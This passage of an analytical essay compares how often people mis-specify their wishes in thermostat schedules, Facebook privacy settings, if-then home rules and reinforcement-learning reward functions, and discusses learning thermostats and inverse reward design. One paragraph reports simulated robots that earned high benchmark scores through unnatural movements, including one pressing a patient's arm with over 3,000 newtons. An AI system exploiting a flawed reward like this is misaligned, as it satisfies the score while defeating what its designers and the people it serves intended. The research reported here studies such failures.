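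The person who overrides a schedule may not be the person who set it. In Revere, 39% of those who answered the second survey said that somebody else also adjusted the thermostat, though only 19 people completed that survey, so the true share could be very different. The Californian log doesn't record who pressed the button or how many people had the app. If one partner schedules 64°F and the other raises it to 70°F every evening, the log would look like one person failing to follow a plan, even though each partner may know exactly what they want.

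### How far people follow a default

In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees* (2013), Brown, Johnstone and colleagues randomly varied the default temperatures in an office building of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and recorded the thermostat settings over six winter weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by an average of 0.38°C, and they attributed about two-thirds of that reduction to occupants' behaviour. This suggests that people's temperature preferences are somewhat loose, because people who always corrected the thermostat to a firm preferred temperature would choose the same setting whatever the default.

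According to the working-paper version, cutting the default by 1°C lowered the chosen settings more than cutting it by 2°C. People may have tolerated the small change, or not noticed it, and corrected the large one. People who had adjusted their thermostats more often before the experiment were less influenced by the default, perhaps because they had stronger preferences or were more used to the controls.

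Research on electricity demand has found a similar pattern. Utilities sometimes adjust customers' thermostats remotely when the grid is under strain. Méndez and colleagues cite earlier work in which overrides cancelled nearly half of the potential reduction in demand, and the size of the temperature change helped predict when people would override it.

The factory setback in Revere was 8°F (about 4.4°C), far larger than either change in the OECD offices. If 3% of residents keep an 8°F setback, the average reduction across all residents is 0.24°F. A 2°F setback would reduce the average slightly more if one resident in eight kept it. The researchers tested only one schedule, so the result doesn't show that people reject all setbacks.

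The OECD results also make it harder to infer a preference from a setting. Like Sunstein's Mary, who liked whichever health plan she was given, an employee might have been content with more than one temperature. Employees don't normally pay for office heating, so even their firmest choices are weak evidence of how they would trade warmth for money at home. The working paper reports no evidence that occupants of shared offices behaved differently from those in single ones. This is mildly surprising if conflict between occupants matters much, though colleagues may be more polite than families about the thermostat.

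People can also keep a default for reasons unrelated to whether they like it. *Nudgeable, to a degree* reports a university experiment in which some students left a default temperature in place because they didn't believe they could change it. Energy use may have fallen, but those students' inaction doesn't show that they agreed to the temperature.

### Whether to believe the schedule or the override

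One view is that the schedule represents what people really want. They write it when they are not cold and are thinking about the whole season and its bills, but they override it because of how they feel at the moment. Brandon and colleagues lean towards this view when they liken users who depart from efficient schedules to patients who don't take their medicine.

The comparison depends on the user and the engineer wanting the same thing. A patient who skips a pill usually still wants to get well, but someone who turns up the heat may never have wanted to save energy as much as the engineers hoped. Brandon and colleagues themselves write that a wish for comfort explains many of the settings more easily than a wish to save energy.

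There is also reason to doubt that the Californian schedules were carefully thought out. People usually entered them on the first day, when they had no experience with the new thermostat. The screen rated the efficiency of their choices and compared them with those of similar households, which may have encouraged people to enter a temperature that looked responsible. Entering 64°F also causes no discomfort until the house gets cold.

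The strongest evidence that the schedule reflects what people wanted is that they kept it. They were clearly able to program the thermostat, yet many continued to override a low setting instead of raising it. Perhaps they couldn't be bothered to change it, or perhaps they liked the heat to stay low unless somebody asked for more. In the second case, the schedule and the overrides are parts of the same plan, and it would be wrong to treat either one alone as the household's preference.

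The evidence from Revere better supports the opposite view, that the override is the real preference. Residents made the same choice on cold nights for weeks. They knew how 62°F felt or could easily find out, and the temperatures they kept matched what they said was comfortable. Residents had not chosen the 62°F schedule, so a poor forecast can't explain the overrides well. Most of them probably wanted a warm apartment, at least at the price they thought they were paying.

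An override is better evidence that somebody is uncomfortable than of the exact temperature they want. Holds in Revere averaged about 75°F, two or three degrees above the temperature residents called most comfortable. Those who used holds may have liked more heat than their neighbours. But anyone who wanted more warmth and thought a thermostat worked like a valve, with a higher setting heating the room faster, would also set it too high.

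Overrides also record mostly one kind of error, because people notice when they are cold but not when the heating is running in an empty house. Suppose a household minds a degree-hour of waste as much as a degree-hour of cold. If its schedule is too cold for an hour on Monday and too warm for an hour after everyone has left on Tuesday, only Monday's error is likely to produce an override. One would therefore expect a log full of requests for more heat even from people who care a good deal about saving energy. A thermostat that learned only from those requests would gradually come to overheat the house.

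A fairer test would make the cost as noticeable as the cold. Researchers could show each adult in the household how much a warmer night adds to the bill, then ask for a preferred temperature both on a comfortable afternoon and at the moment of an override. If the answers agree, the household has a stable preference and its schedule should follow it. If someone sees the same cost both times but chooses 64°F in the afternoon and 70°F at night, ignorance of the cost can't explain the difference, but weak will or a poor forecast of how cold the night would feel still could.

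Payments could show how much people mind discomfort. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (2025) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen households were encouraged to let their thermostats respond to the price of electricity. The feature cut air conditioning during the most expensive afternoon hours and let homes get warmer than their owners preferred, mainly where people were usually at home. Some owners may have thought the saving was worth the discomfort, while others may not have noticed the change or known how to stop it.

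A newer field experiment, registered in June, addresses the trade-off more directly. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Willingness to Accept Discomfort* (Brown, Myers and Shaffer, 2026), households with smart thermostats face especially high electricity prices at peak times. If people keep overriding when cooling is expensive and they know the price, it will be much harder to call their overrides a mistake.

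## Error rates in privacy settings, if-then rules and reward functions

In most thermostat studies, researchers checked people's settings without first asking what they wanted. Researchers have compared settings with preferences for privacy on Facebook, where people can look at one of their own posts, see who can read it and say whether that is right. Others have tested if-then rules for home devices and the reward functions that specialists write for learning systems.

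### Facebook posts

Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin, in *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, compared the intentions of 65 Columbia University students with their actual Facebook settings in late 2010. Each student filled in a table of 12 topics, such as alcohol, religion and family, and four audiences: friends, friends of friends, members of the Columbia network, and everyone. For each of the 48 combinations, students said whether they wanted to show such posts, wanted to hide them, or didn't care.

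A program then sorted the students' posts into topics by keyword. The researchers created four Facebook profiles, one for each audience, and checked which posts each profile could open. The program flagged over 1,000 possible mismatches per student. Many must have been false alarms, since a keyword search can't distinguish "shot" meaning a drink from "shot" in sport, so the students reviewed the flagged posts and decided which combinations contained a real mistake.

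All 65 students confirmed at least one mismatch between their Facebook settings and what they wanted to share. Among them, 94% were showing something they wanted to hide, and 85% were hiding something they wanted to show. Yet 95% had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy, and 91% said they had never had a harmful leak on Facebook. Those answers may have been sincere, since a stranger who reads a post usually leaves no sign of it, so the owner rarely finds out.

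All 65 students had mistakes in their settings, so the true share among similar students is very likely above 95%, but a single mistake was enough for a student to count. The students confirmed 1,191 mistakes in total, or about 18 each, which is 38% of the 48 combinations. The 38% is also hard to interpret, because a single visible post made the whole combination a mistake. A student who hid 99 of 100 posts about drinking would have the same result as one who hid none.

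The students planned to take no action on 76% of the mistakes they found, and only 58% of students intended to correct any. If a mis-specification has to be something the user wants changed, then arguably only the mistakes that students meant to fix should count. The rate would then fall from 100% to 58% of students, and from 38% to about 9% of combinations.

That would probably be too strict, since people can want a post hidden and still not think it worth the effort. Facebook organised its general settings by type of content, such as photos or events, and not by topic, so hiding every mention of alcohol meant finding and changing the posts one at a time. On the other hand, some students may have confirmed mistakes that didn't much bother them because a researcher had shown them the posts. Madejski and colleagues conclude that Facebook's basic approach to privacy controls can't be fixed.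 Their results show that something was going wrong, but they didn't investigate the causes, which they thought would take interviews.

### Photos picked at random

For *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings* (2011), Liu, Gummadi and colleagues paid 200 American users of Mechanical Turk $1 each in May 2011 to install a Facebook application. It selected up to ten of each user's photos, without searching for sensitive posts, and asked who should ideally be able to view and comment on each one, with five possible answers from "only me" to "everyone". It also read each photo's actual setting from Facebook.

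The setting differed from the owner's answer for 63% of the 907 photos the program picked at random. Of these photos, 443 were visible to too many people and 132 to too few. The most common mismatch, at 19% of all the photos, was a photo open to everyone on Facebook that its owner wanted to share with friends only.

In 221 of the 575 mismatches, the setting was only one step away from the owner's answer, such as "friends of friends" instead of "friends". If only larger differences count, the error rate is 39%.

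Facebook's default at the time was to show everything to everyone, which explains part of the result. Of the randomly chosen photos open to everyone, 71% had the wrong setting, compared with 57% of the rest. Liu and colleagues also asked about 768 photos whose owners had changed the setting from the default, and 61% of those settings were wrong too. The errors in that group were more balanced, with 254 photos shown too widely and 218 too narrowly. A bad default therefore seems to explain the direction of the errors better than their number.

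People who had changed a setting could still have the wrong one for a particular photo because Facebook applied one setting to each album. Someone who wanted to hide one picture in a holiday album had to move it or restrict the whole album, so the album may already have had the best setting available. Others may have chosen correctly when they uploaded the photo and changed their minds after a new job or a break-up.

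The survey question may also have exaggerated the problem, because it covered viewing and commenting together. Owners who were happy for strangers to see a photo but not comment on it would have had to name a smaller audience, and the researchers would have recorded the photo as too widely shared. Careless answers are less of a concern, because if one respondent in ten had clicked at random among the five options, the error rate for everyone else would still be about 62%.

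An older survey found a much lower error rate because, like the thermostat photographs from Wisconsin, it tested whether people knew their settings. According to Madejski and colleagues, Acquisti and Gross questioned 209 Facebook users in 2006 and found that 77% knew how visible their profiles were. But people can know who sees a photo and still want a different audience. Facebook was also a simpler site in 2006, and it changed its privacy menu again soon after the 2011 survey, so none of these rates describes the site today.

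### Rules that confuse events with states

Many home devices and online services let people write rules of the form "if this happens, do that", which researchers call trigger-action programming. One such service, IFTTT ("if this, then that"), had millions of users by 2015. In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) studied how people understood these rules. They pointed out that the services tended to hide the difference between events, which happen at a moment, such as a window opening, and states, which last for some time, such as a window being open.

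Suppose a household writes the rule "if the window is open, turn the heating off". They think of the trigger as a state and expect the heating to come back on when the window closes, but the system treats the trigger as an event. The house starts at 70°F and cools by 2°F an hour without heating.

| Time | What happens | What the household expects | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Somebody opens the window | Heating goes off | Turns the heating off |
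| 7:20 | Somebody closes the window | Heating comes back on | Nothing |
| 12:00 | The family comes home | A house at 70°F | Nothing, and the house is at 60°F |

The same rule can also fail in the other direction. If the window is already open when the household switches the rule on, no opening event occurs, so the heating keeps running. A separate rule that turns the heating on at eight will do so even if the window is open.

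Actions can be ambiguous too. Huang and Cakmak divide them into instantaneous actions, such as sending a message; extended actions, such as brewing a pot of coffee, which take a while and then end by themselves; and sustained actions, such as turning on a light, which last until something ends them. A person who writes "if I am in the kitchen, turn on the light" may assume that the light will go off when they leave, but they would not expect a similar rule to unsend a message. In Huang and Cakmak's two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a given behaviour.

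Rules can also have too few triggers. In *Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes*, Nandi and Ernst (2016) developed a program that uses a rule's action to work out which triggers the rule needs. Suppose a rule should extend an awning when it is hot and sunny, but the system checks the rule only when the temperature crosses 77°F. If that happens at 10 a.m. under a cloudy sky and the sun comes out at noon, the awning stays in all afternoon, even though it is hot and sunny.

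*Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* tested with 85 non-programmers whether better wording would reduce confusion between events and states. They tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, as an engineer might. But "when" may have been no better than "if" at helping them tell the two apart, perhaps because English speakers also use "when" for states, as in "when the window is open".

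### How often people get rules wrong

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) identifies ten kinds of bug involving timing, the order of steps and mistaken expectations, and reports an online experiment with 153 people. The researchers showed each person a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked what would happen. For most kinds of bug, participants found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it contained the bug. This is good evidence that people would miss such bugs when reading a rule, but weaker evidence about how often they write them, because participants judged rules that somebody else had written for a purpose they didn't share.

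A later survey asked 447 people to write policies for a smart home, identify risky patterns in rules and correct faulty ones. According to its abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, over 90% wrote an appropriate policy in some scenarios and nobody did in others, so the error rate for writing policies ranged from under 10% to 100%.

The participants also did not always object to the patterns that safety tools flag as mistakes. One such pattern, a pair of rules that lock and unlock the same door on the same trigger, is hard to defend. But a rule that looks wasteful or risky to an engineer may do what its owner wants, just as a thermostat hold can, so the number of bugs that software finds does not measure how many rules are mis-specified.

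People may do better if they describe the result they want and let the system write the rules. A program called AutoTap accepts statements such as "the heating should never be on while the window is open", translates them into formal logic and writes or repairs the rules. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes with it than when they wrote rules themselves. But statements can be incomplete too. Keeping the heating off permanently would satisfy the one above, so the household would also have to say when it wants to be warm.

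### Reward functions and the people who write them

A reward function has the same weakness, because a system that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) will pursue whatever the function rewards. The function is often a weighted sum of features, and the designer has to choose the weights. For a self-driving car, it might add points for progress and subtract them for driving close to other cars.

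Suppose a car gets one point for each metre it gains and loses *w* points for each second it spends close to another car. Overtaking gains 20 metres and puts the car close to another for three seconds, so it will overtake if *w* is below about 6.7. A designer who wants it to wait needs a higher weight. But on an empty road the car drives the same way with *w* at 1 or at 10, so the designer can't discover that the weight is wrong by testing there.

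The people in most of these studies were experts who knew how the system turned a reward into behaviour. They could also change a weight and check the effect within the hour, which thermostat owners rarely do. Since even experts got the specification wrong, confusing buttons and false beliefs about the machine can't be the only causes. Part of the trouble must come from turning a preference into numbers that also work in situations nobody has tried. Ordinary users could still have lower error rates, because balancing eight weights is much harder than entering a bedtime.

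In a 2023 study of such specialists, Serena Booth and colleagues found that people who tuned rewards by trial and error overfitted them to one learning algorithm. The rewards they chose suited that algorithm's quirks and could work badly with another. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that tuning as few as four weights is surprisingly difficult, even in a world small enough for a program to list every situation.

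He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The experts had ten minutes to learn what the features did, and then revised their rewards over four rounds as they saw new traffic situations. Cars and obstacles could be arranged in several hundred thousand ways, too many to test. The researchers compared choosing each new situation at random, by how crowded the road was, and with an algorithm that looked for the situation likely to reveal most about what the designer wanted. The algorithm builds on inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants.

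Nobody knew the experts' true preferences, so the researchers counted failures on seven tests, including collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable braking. Rewards designed with the algorithm's help produced the fewest failures. The experts also rated the resulting drives, and some of those they disliked most had passed all seven tests. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a crash. The tests also didn't cover tailgating, so a count of failures would understate how often the car drove in a way its designer disliked. The count could also overstate this, since hard braking is sometimes the right response.

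*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) avoided this problem by giving people a target. The researchers showed non-expert online workers the path a robot should take and had them move sliders to find a reward function that produced it. In one version, the workers had to find a single reward function for all the training environments. In the other, they designed a separate one for each environment and a program combined them. The researchers measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, which is the same idea as the loss from a wrong thermostat setting.

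Working on one environment at a time took about half as long as working on all of them at once, and it cut regret in new environments by an average of 69.8%. When people had to satisfy every environment at once, fixing the path in one often spoiled it in another. Everyone could see exactly what they were aiming for, so uncertainty about what they wanted can't explain the difference. The advantage mostly disappeared when every environment contained all the features, because each environment was then nearly as complicated as the full set.

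### Checking a reward against preferences

A designer can also check whether a reward function ranks examples of behaviour in the same order as a person would. Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate. The practitioners had to tune eight weights in a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. They were trying to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better one in each. They saw 15 of these pairs and knew that landing on the pad mattered most.

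After every change, all the practitioners could see the total score that their reward gave to each clip. Six of them also saw an alignment score. If there are no ties, it is:

alignment = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

Scores range from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement. A reward function scores 0.6 if it agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on the other three.

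The researchers then trained landers on each final reward and tested them. Landers touched down on the pad 63% of the time with rewards from the group that had seen the alignment score, and 20% of the time with rewards from the five people who had not. The standard error for those five is also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. The alignment score looks promising, but a different result for one or two people could have eliminated the difference between the groups.

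A landing can also fail when the reward is correctly specified. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) points out that a reward can match what its designer wants and still be too hard to learn from. If a lander gets points only for a perfect landing, it may never make one during training. So some of the four unsuccessful practitioners may have described the goal correctly but given the lander too little guidance on how to reach it.

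In the same work, the researchers tested whether robots with high scores behave as people intended. They trained robots on rewards that language models wrote and revised, then compared the robots' scores on a benchmark's own reward with ratings by two members of the team. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the available reward, but the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. To check that these were not flukes of training, the researchers wrote movements by hand. Hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place earned similar scores, so the flaw was in the benchmark's reward.

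Whether an odd walk is an error depends on what the designer wanted. Someone who only needs the robot to cross a room may not mind if it flails, and the two raters agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed a task. The reward was much more clearly wrong in another case, where a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

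### Comparing the error rates

| System | Population | Measure of intent | Error rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 65 students | Show or hide, by topic and audience, then confirmed | 100% of people; 38% of combinations | Owners would leave most of the errors alone |
| Facebook photos | 200 online workers | Ideal audience for each photo | 63% of random photos | One question covered both viewing and commenting |
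| Smart-home policies | 447 online participants | Scenarios set by researchers | Under 10% to 100%, by scenario | Not the participants' own homes or wishes |
| Driving rewards | 14 robotics experts | Seven tests of bad driving, plus experts' ratings | No single rate | Tests missed some bad driving |
| Lunar Lander rewards | 11 practitioners | Another person's choices between clips | 80% of landings failed without an alignment score, 37% with one | Tiny groups; some rewards may only have been hard to learn from |
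| Humanoid robots' benchmark reward | 9 high-scoring robots | Two researchers' ratings | All 9 unnatural | An unnatural movement may still be acceptable |

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged because they count different things. The Facebook posts alone give an error rate of 100% if one counts people, or 38% if one counts combinations of topic and audience. Suppose every setting has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A person with 48 settings then has a 91% chance of at least one error, while a household with eight entries in its thermostat schedule has a 34% chance. Counting people would make Facebook look nearly three times as error-prone as the thermostat, although each setting is equally reliable.

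The Lunar Lander figure counts landings, but even several thousand test landings would reflect the choices of only 11 people. Liu's photo data has a milder form of this problem because the 907 photos came from 578 albums and fewer than 200 people. One careless decision about an album could give several photos the wrong privacy setting, so the published margin of error of about three percentage points is probably too narrow.

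Researchers also chose many of the tasks because they expected people to struggle. Madejski and colleagues picked topics on which students would have strong opinions, and Muslimani and colleagues picked Lunar Lander partly because its eight weights differ so much in size. Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011), in *Oops, I Did it Again*, went further by giving Facebook users sharing tasks that the site's settings made impossible, to see whether they would notice. This is a sensible way to study how people cope with a bad interface, but the failure rate does not measure how often users need to do something the settings don't allow.

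The error rate on Liu's random photos is the closest estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers chose those photos without regard to difficulty. To get a similar figure for if-then rules, researchers would have to ask people about randomly chosen rules already running in their own homes. Blase Ur and colleagues collected 224,590 rules that users had created on IFTTT, but a stored rule doesn't show what its creator meant it to do.

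## Systems that treat settings and adjustments as evidence of preferences

A system can treat each setting or adjustment as evidence of what the user wants, instead of taking it literally, and act on the most likely explanation. This can correct some of the user's mistakes, but it can also override settings that were right.

### How adjustments become a schedule

In October 2011, Nest Labs released the first mass-market American thermostat with machine learning. Its Auto-Schedule feature builds a schedule from the temperatures people choose on the dial or in an app, so they don't have to program one.

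Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* describes the process for models up to the third generation. On the first day, the thermostat adds each temperature someone chooses to its schedule and keeps that temperature until someone changes it. It is sensitive to every adjustment for about a week. After that, it needs at least two similar changes before it alters the schedule, and how widely it applies them depends on the days they were made.

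| Similar adjustments on | Days on which the schedule changes |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

Suppose the household with someone at home on Wednesdays has a learned schedule of 62°F from nine to five on weekdays. If that person turns the heat up to 70°F at nine on two consecutive Wednesdays, the thermostat starts heating the house every Wednesday, without anyone editing the schedule. But if a child is ill one week and the person turns the heat up on Wednesday and Thursday, the thermostat applies the change to every weekday. The house is then heated while empty on four days out of five, which raises the average loss from 12.8 points a weekday to 51.2, the same as a permanent hold at 70°F.

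A motion sensor may limit the unneeded heating, since the thermostat can switch to an energy-saving temperature when it detects nobody at home. Users can also enter part of the schedule by hand, and according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, the learning feature does not change those entries. Without either safeguard, somebody would have to turn the heat down on two more days to reverse what the thermostat learned, but on most weekdays nobody is at home to notice the problem.

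The thermostat chooses only temperatures that somebody has set at least once. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) explains that people in early trials were unhappy when the thermostat saved energy by picking lower temperatures they had never set. When the thermostat came with a ready-made schedule, they over-adjusted and wasted more energy than if they had started without one. Some of the Revere residents who held their apartments at about 75°F may have been reacting to the factory schedule in the same way.

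Nest's 2014 redesign treated every adjustment as a statement of preference and a lack of adjustments as a sign of satisfaction. The second assumption is riskier. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes a woman who found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of changing the temperature. Anyone who took her inaction for satisfaction would have concluded that she liked the cold. She found the Nest easy to adjust, so leaving it alone would be better evidence that she was comfortable.

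Nest Labs tested the redesign for six weeks in late summer. It told all participants they were getting a new version but gave half of them the old one. People with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited the schedule 31% less often, which suggests it suited them better, although Nest Labs did not report how many people took part. Participants' opinions were less informative, because 46% of those with the new version said they preferred it, but 36% of those who had unknowingly kept the old one also said they preferred what they believed was the new version.

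### Owners' experience of a learning thermostat

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households with Nest thermostats in 2012, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. In all but one household, the person mainly in charge of the thermostat was a man, and most participants were good with technology and fairly affluent. They probably had less trouble with the device than most people would.

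One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February but by August was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had visited and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down. "Once you turn it down, then it learns that," he complained. The thermostat had recorded a time and a temperature but had no information about the visitor. If she had moved in, the same adjustments would have been worth learning.

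Nine participants thought the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight thought it learned badly. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or a steady temperature. An ordinary programmable thermostat would also suit them if they could program it, so the learning feature mainly spared them the programming. People who changed the temperature to suit the circumstances had more trouble.

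Some owners changed their behaviour to control what the thermostat learned. One man enjoyed playing with the dial for a week, found that the resulting schedule was "all over the map", erased it and limited himself to three adjustments a day. Another entered a schedule by hand because he thought his family chose wasteful temperatures and he didn't want the thermostat to learn them. This caution makes the evidence less reliable, because someone who puts up with a chilly room to avoid affecting the schedule will look satisfied with the temperature.

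The motion sensor was also sometimes wrong about whether anyone was home. A man working at home noticed that his house had warmed to about 80°F because the thermostat had treated it as empty. He switched the feature off, but was so unsure whether this had worked that he walked past the thermostat every hour for the next six hours. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was away. In four of the ten diary households, the sensor failed at least once to turn down the heating or cooling when everyone left.

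Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag an unusual adjustment so that the thermostat does not learn from it. The father could easily have done this during his daughter's visit. But someone who has just started getting up earlier may not know whether the change will last, and Yang and Newman acknowledge that exceptions may be easier to identify afterwards.

An option on Google's fourth-generation thermostat partly addresses this. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, owners can let the thermostat change the schedule automatically or have it send each change as a suggestion to accept or reject. By the time a suggestion arrives, they have had longer to see whether the new habit will last.

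### Whether learning saves energy

Most independent evaluations of these thermostats measured fuel use, not whether the schedules suited the owners. In 2013 and 2014, the Indiana utility Vectren installed 300 Nests and 300 ordinary programmable thermostats in the homes of customers who had been using manual ones. *Evaluation of the 2013–2014 Programmable and Smart Thermostat Program* (Aarish, Perussi and colleagues, 2014) compared these customers' bills with those of customers who kept manual thermostats.

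| | Nest | Programmable thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in heating gas | 12.5% (range 11% to 14%) | 5.0% (range 4% to 6%) |
| Saving in cooling electricity | 13.9% (range 9% to 19%) | 13.1% (range 7% to 19%) |

On winter weekdays, the homes with a Nest averaged 0.7°F cooler during the day than those with a programmable thermostat. Aarish and colleagues assume the Nest's motion sensor caused the difference. If so, much of the extra saving came from detecting that a house was empty, which is easier than inferring what temperature its owners like.

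The two groups were not perfectly matched. Households needed an internet connection to get a Nest, and the Nest group had used 21% more electricity for cooling before the programme began. But results were similar at a second Indiana utility. Aarish and Jones's *Smart Thermostats and the Triple Bottom Line* reports that customers there used 13.4% less gas for heating with a Nest and 7.8% less with a programmable thermostat.

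Elsewhere the savings have been less consistent. Google Nest (2024) averaged eight independent studies from 2014 to 2016 and found savings of 10% for heating and 13% for cooling. It left out evaluations of utilities' rebate programmes, some of which found low or negative savings. It argued that people who buy smart thermostats are also more likely to have a baby, extend their house or buy an electric car, all of which use more energy. That objection is fair, but Google Nest sells the thermostats and chose which studies to count.

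*Smart Thermostats* (Lusson, 2020) reviews results from several states and finds large differences. In one Californian study, households used significantly more electricity after getting a smart thermostat. In another study, of three models in 2,207 homes, savings ranged from 1% to 5% for electricity and from 0% to 4% for gas.

Energy savings should vary somewhat if thermostats do what their owners want. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, a study of homes with heat pumps in Washington State, found that people changed their settings in both directions after getting a Nest. A thermostat that follows its users' preferences more closely will reduce energy use in homes where they want less heat and increase it where they want more.

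Nest also offers Seasonal Savings, which moves the schedule towards more efficient temperatures in very small steps over a few weeks. It can stop or reverse the changes if people's adjustments suggest discomfort. Google Nest reports average savings of 4.1% for heating and 3.3% for cooling in randomised trials. Customers choose to join, but the feature still treats a lack of adjustments as acceptance of temperatures they didn't pick. As in the OECD offices, people may not notice such small steps.

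### Inverse reward design

Auto-Schedule uses simple rules, such as waiting for two similar changes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) presents a more general method for inferring what a person wants from a reward function they wrote.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to encounter only dirt and grass, so her reward function doesn't cover lava. If the robot comes to a field of lava and follows the function literally, it may drive straight through.

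Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice chose a reward function that would make the robot behave well in the environment she had in mind. The function she wrote is then an observation about what she wants, made in a known setting. Let *w* be the weights in her true reward, *p* the weights she wrote down and *M* the environment she was designing for. The probability that she would write *p* is:

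P(*p* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ(*p*))

Here φ(*p*) counts what the robot does on average in *M* when it follows *p*, such as the number of steps it takes and squares of grass it crosses. Multiplying each count by its true weight and adding the results gives *w* · φ(*p*), the robot's true reward in *M*. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best function available.

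Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward after seeing what she wrote:

P(*w* | *p*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ(*p*)) / Z(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability of *w* before seeing the function. Z(*w*) sums the same exponential over every function Alice could have written, so the formula compares her choice with the alternatives.

Suppose Alice had only two functions to choose from. Both subtract one point for each step, and the one that represents disliking grass subtracts another point for each step on grass.

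| Function Alice writes | What the robot does in training | True reward if she dislikes grass | True reward if she doesn't mind grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises grass | 8 steps, none on grass | −8 | −8 |
| Ignores grass | 6 steps, 4 on grass | −10 | −6 |

With β at 1, she has an 88% chance of writing the first function if she dislikes grass and a 12% chance if she doesn't mind it. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, seeing the first function makes it 88% likely that she dislikes grass.

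Her choice provides no information about lava because the training environment contains none. The lava count is zero, so multiplying it by any weight gives zero. Every lava weight therefore fits her choice equally well, and the robot should remain as uncertain about lava as it was before.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose each square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, with equal probability, and a shortcut across two of them saves four steps, worth one point each. The average value of lava is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible true rewards and had the robot choose the path that did best under the worst of them. If lava is worth −10 points a square, the shortcut loses 20 points and saves only four, so the robot goes round.

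"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The experiment measured how often the robot entered lava when it followed the written reward literally and when it used inverse reward design.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave no reliable guidance about it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but in the test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that relied only on the first sensor would head for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design had no basis for preferring either sensor, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

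The hardest version had no lava indicator, and the robot had to work from 50 numbers describing each square. Inverse reward design still helped, but it did worse when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. That program could label lava as the target before inverse reward design could make the robot cautious.

These were small simulations, and the researchers generated the written rewards themselves instead of asking people to design them. Calculating Z(*w*) exactly would require working out how the robot would behave under every alternative function, so they approximated it. The method can fail if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will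 be important.

The same reasoning applies to a thermostat schedule entered in mild weather. Suppose a household sets the night temperature to 62°F in October, when the house never cools below 66°F. The furnace would stay off at any setting below 66°F, so the choice is weak evidence that the household would accept a 62°F bedroom in January. A thermostat designed to be cautious would confirm the setting with the household before letting the house get that cold.

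But the household may have been thinking of January when it chose 62°F over 65°F. A thermostat has no record of the weather its owner had in mind, whereas an engineer can record the environments used to test a robot.

### What a thermostat on hold reveals

To infer a preference from a setting, a system must estimate how often people with different preferences end up with that setting. Suppose that half of all households want a constant 70°F, and 90% of them have their thermostat on hold at that temperature. The other half want a setback, but 40% of them have their thermostat on hold at 70°F because they tried to enter a schedule and failed.

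Out of 1,000 households, 450 would be on hold because they want a constant temperature and 200 because they couldn't enter a setback. The chance that a household on hold wants a setback is therefore:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 31%

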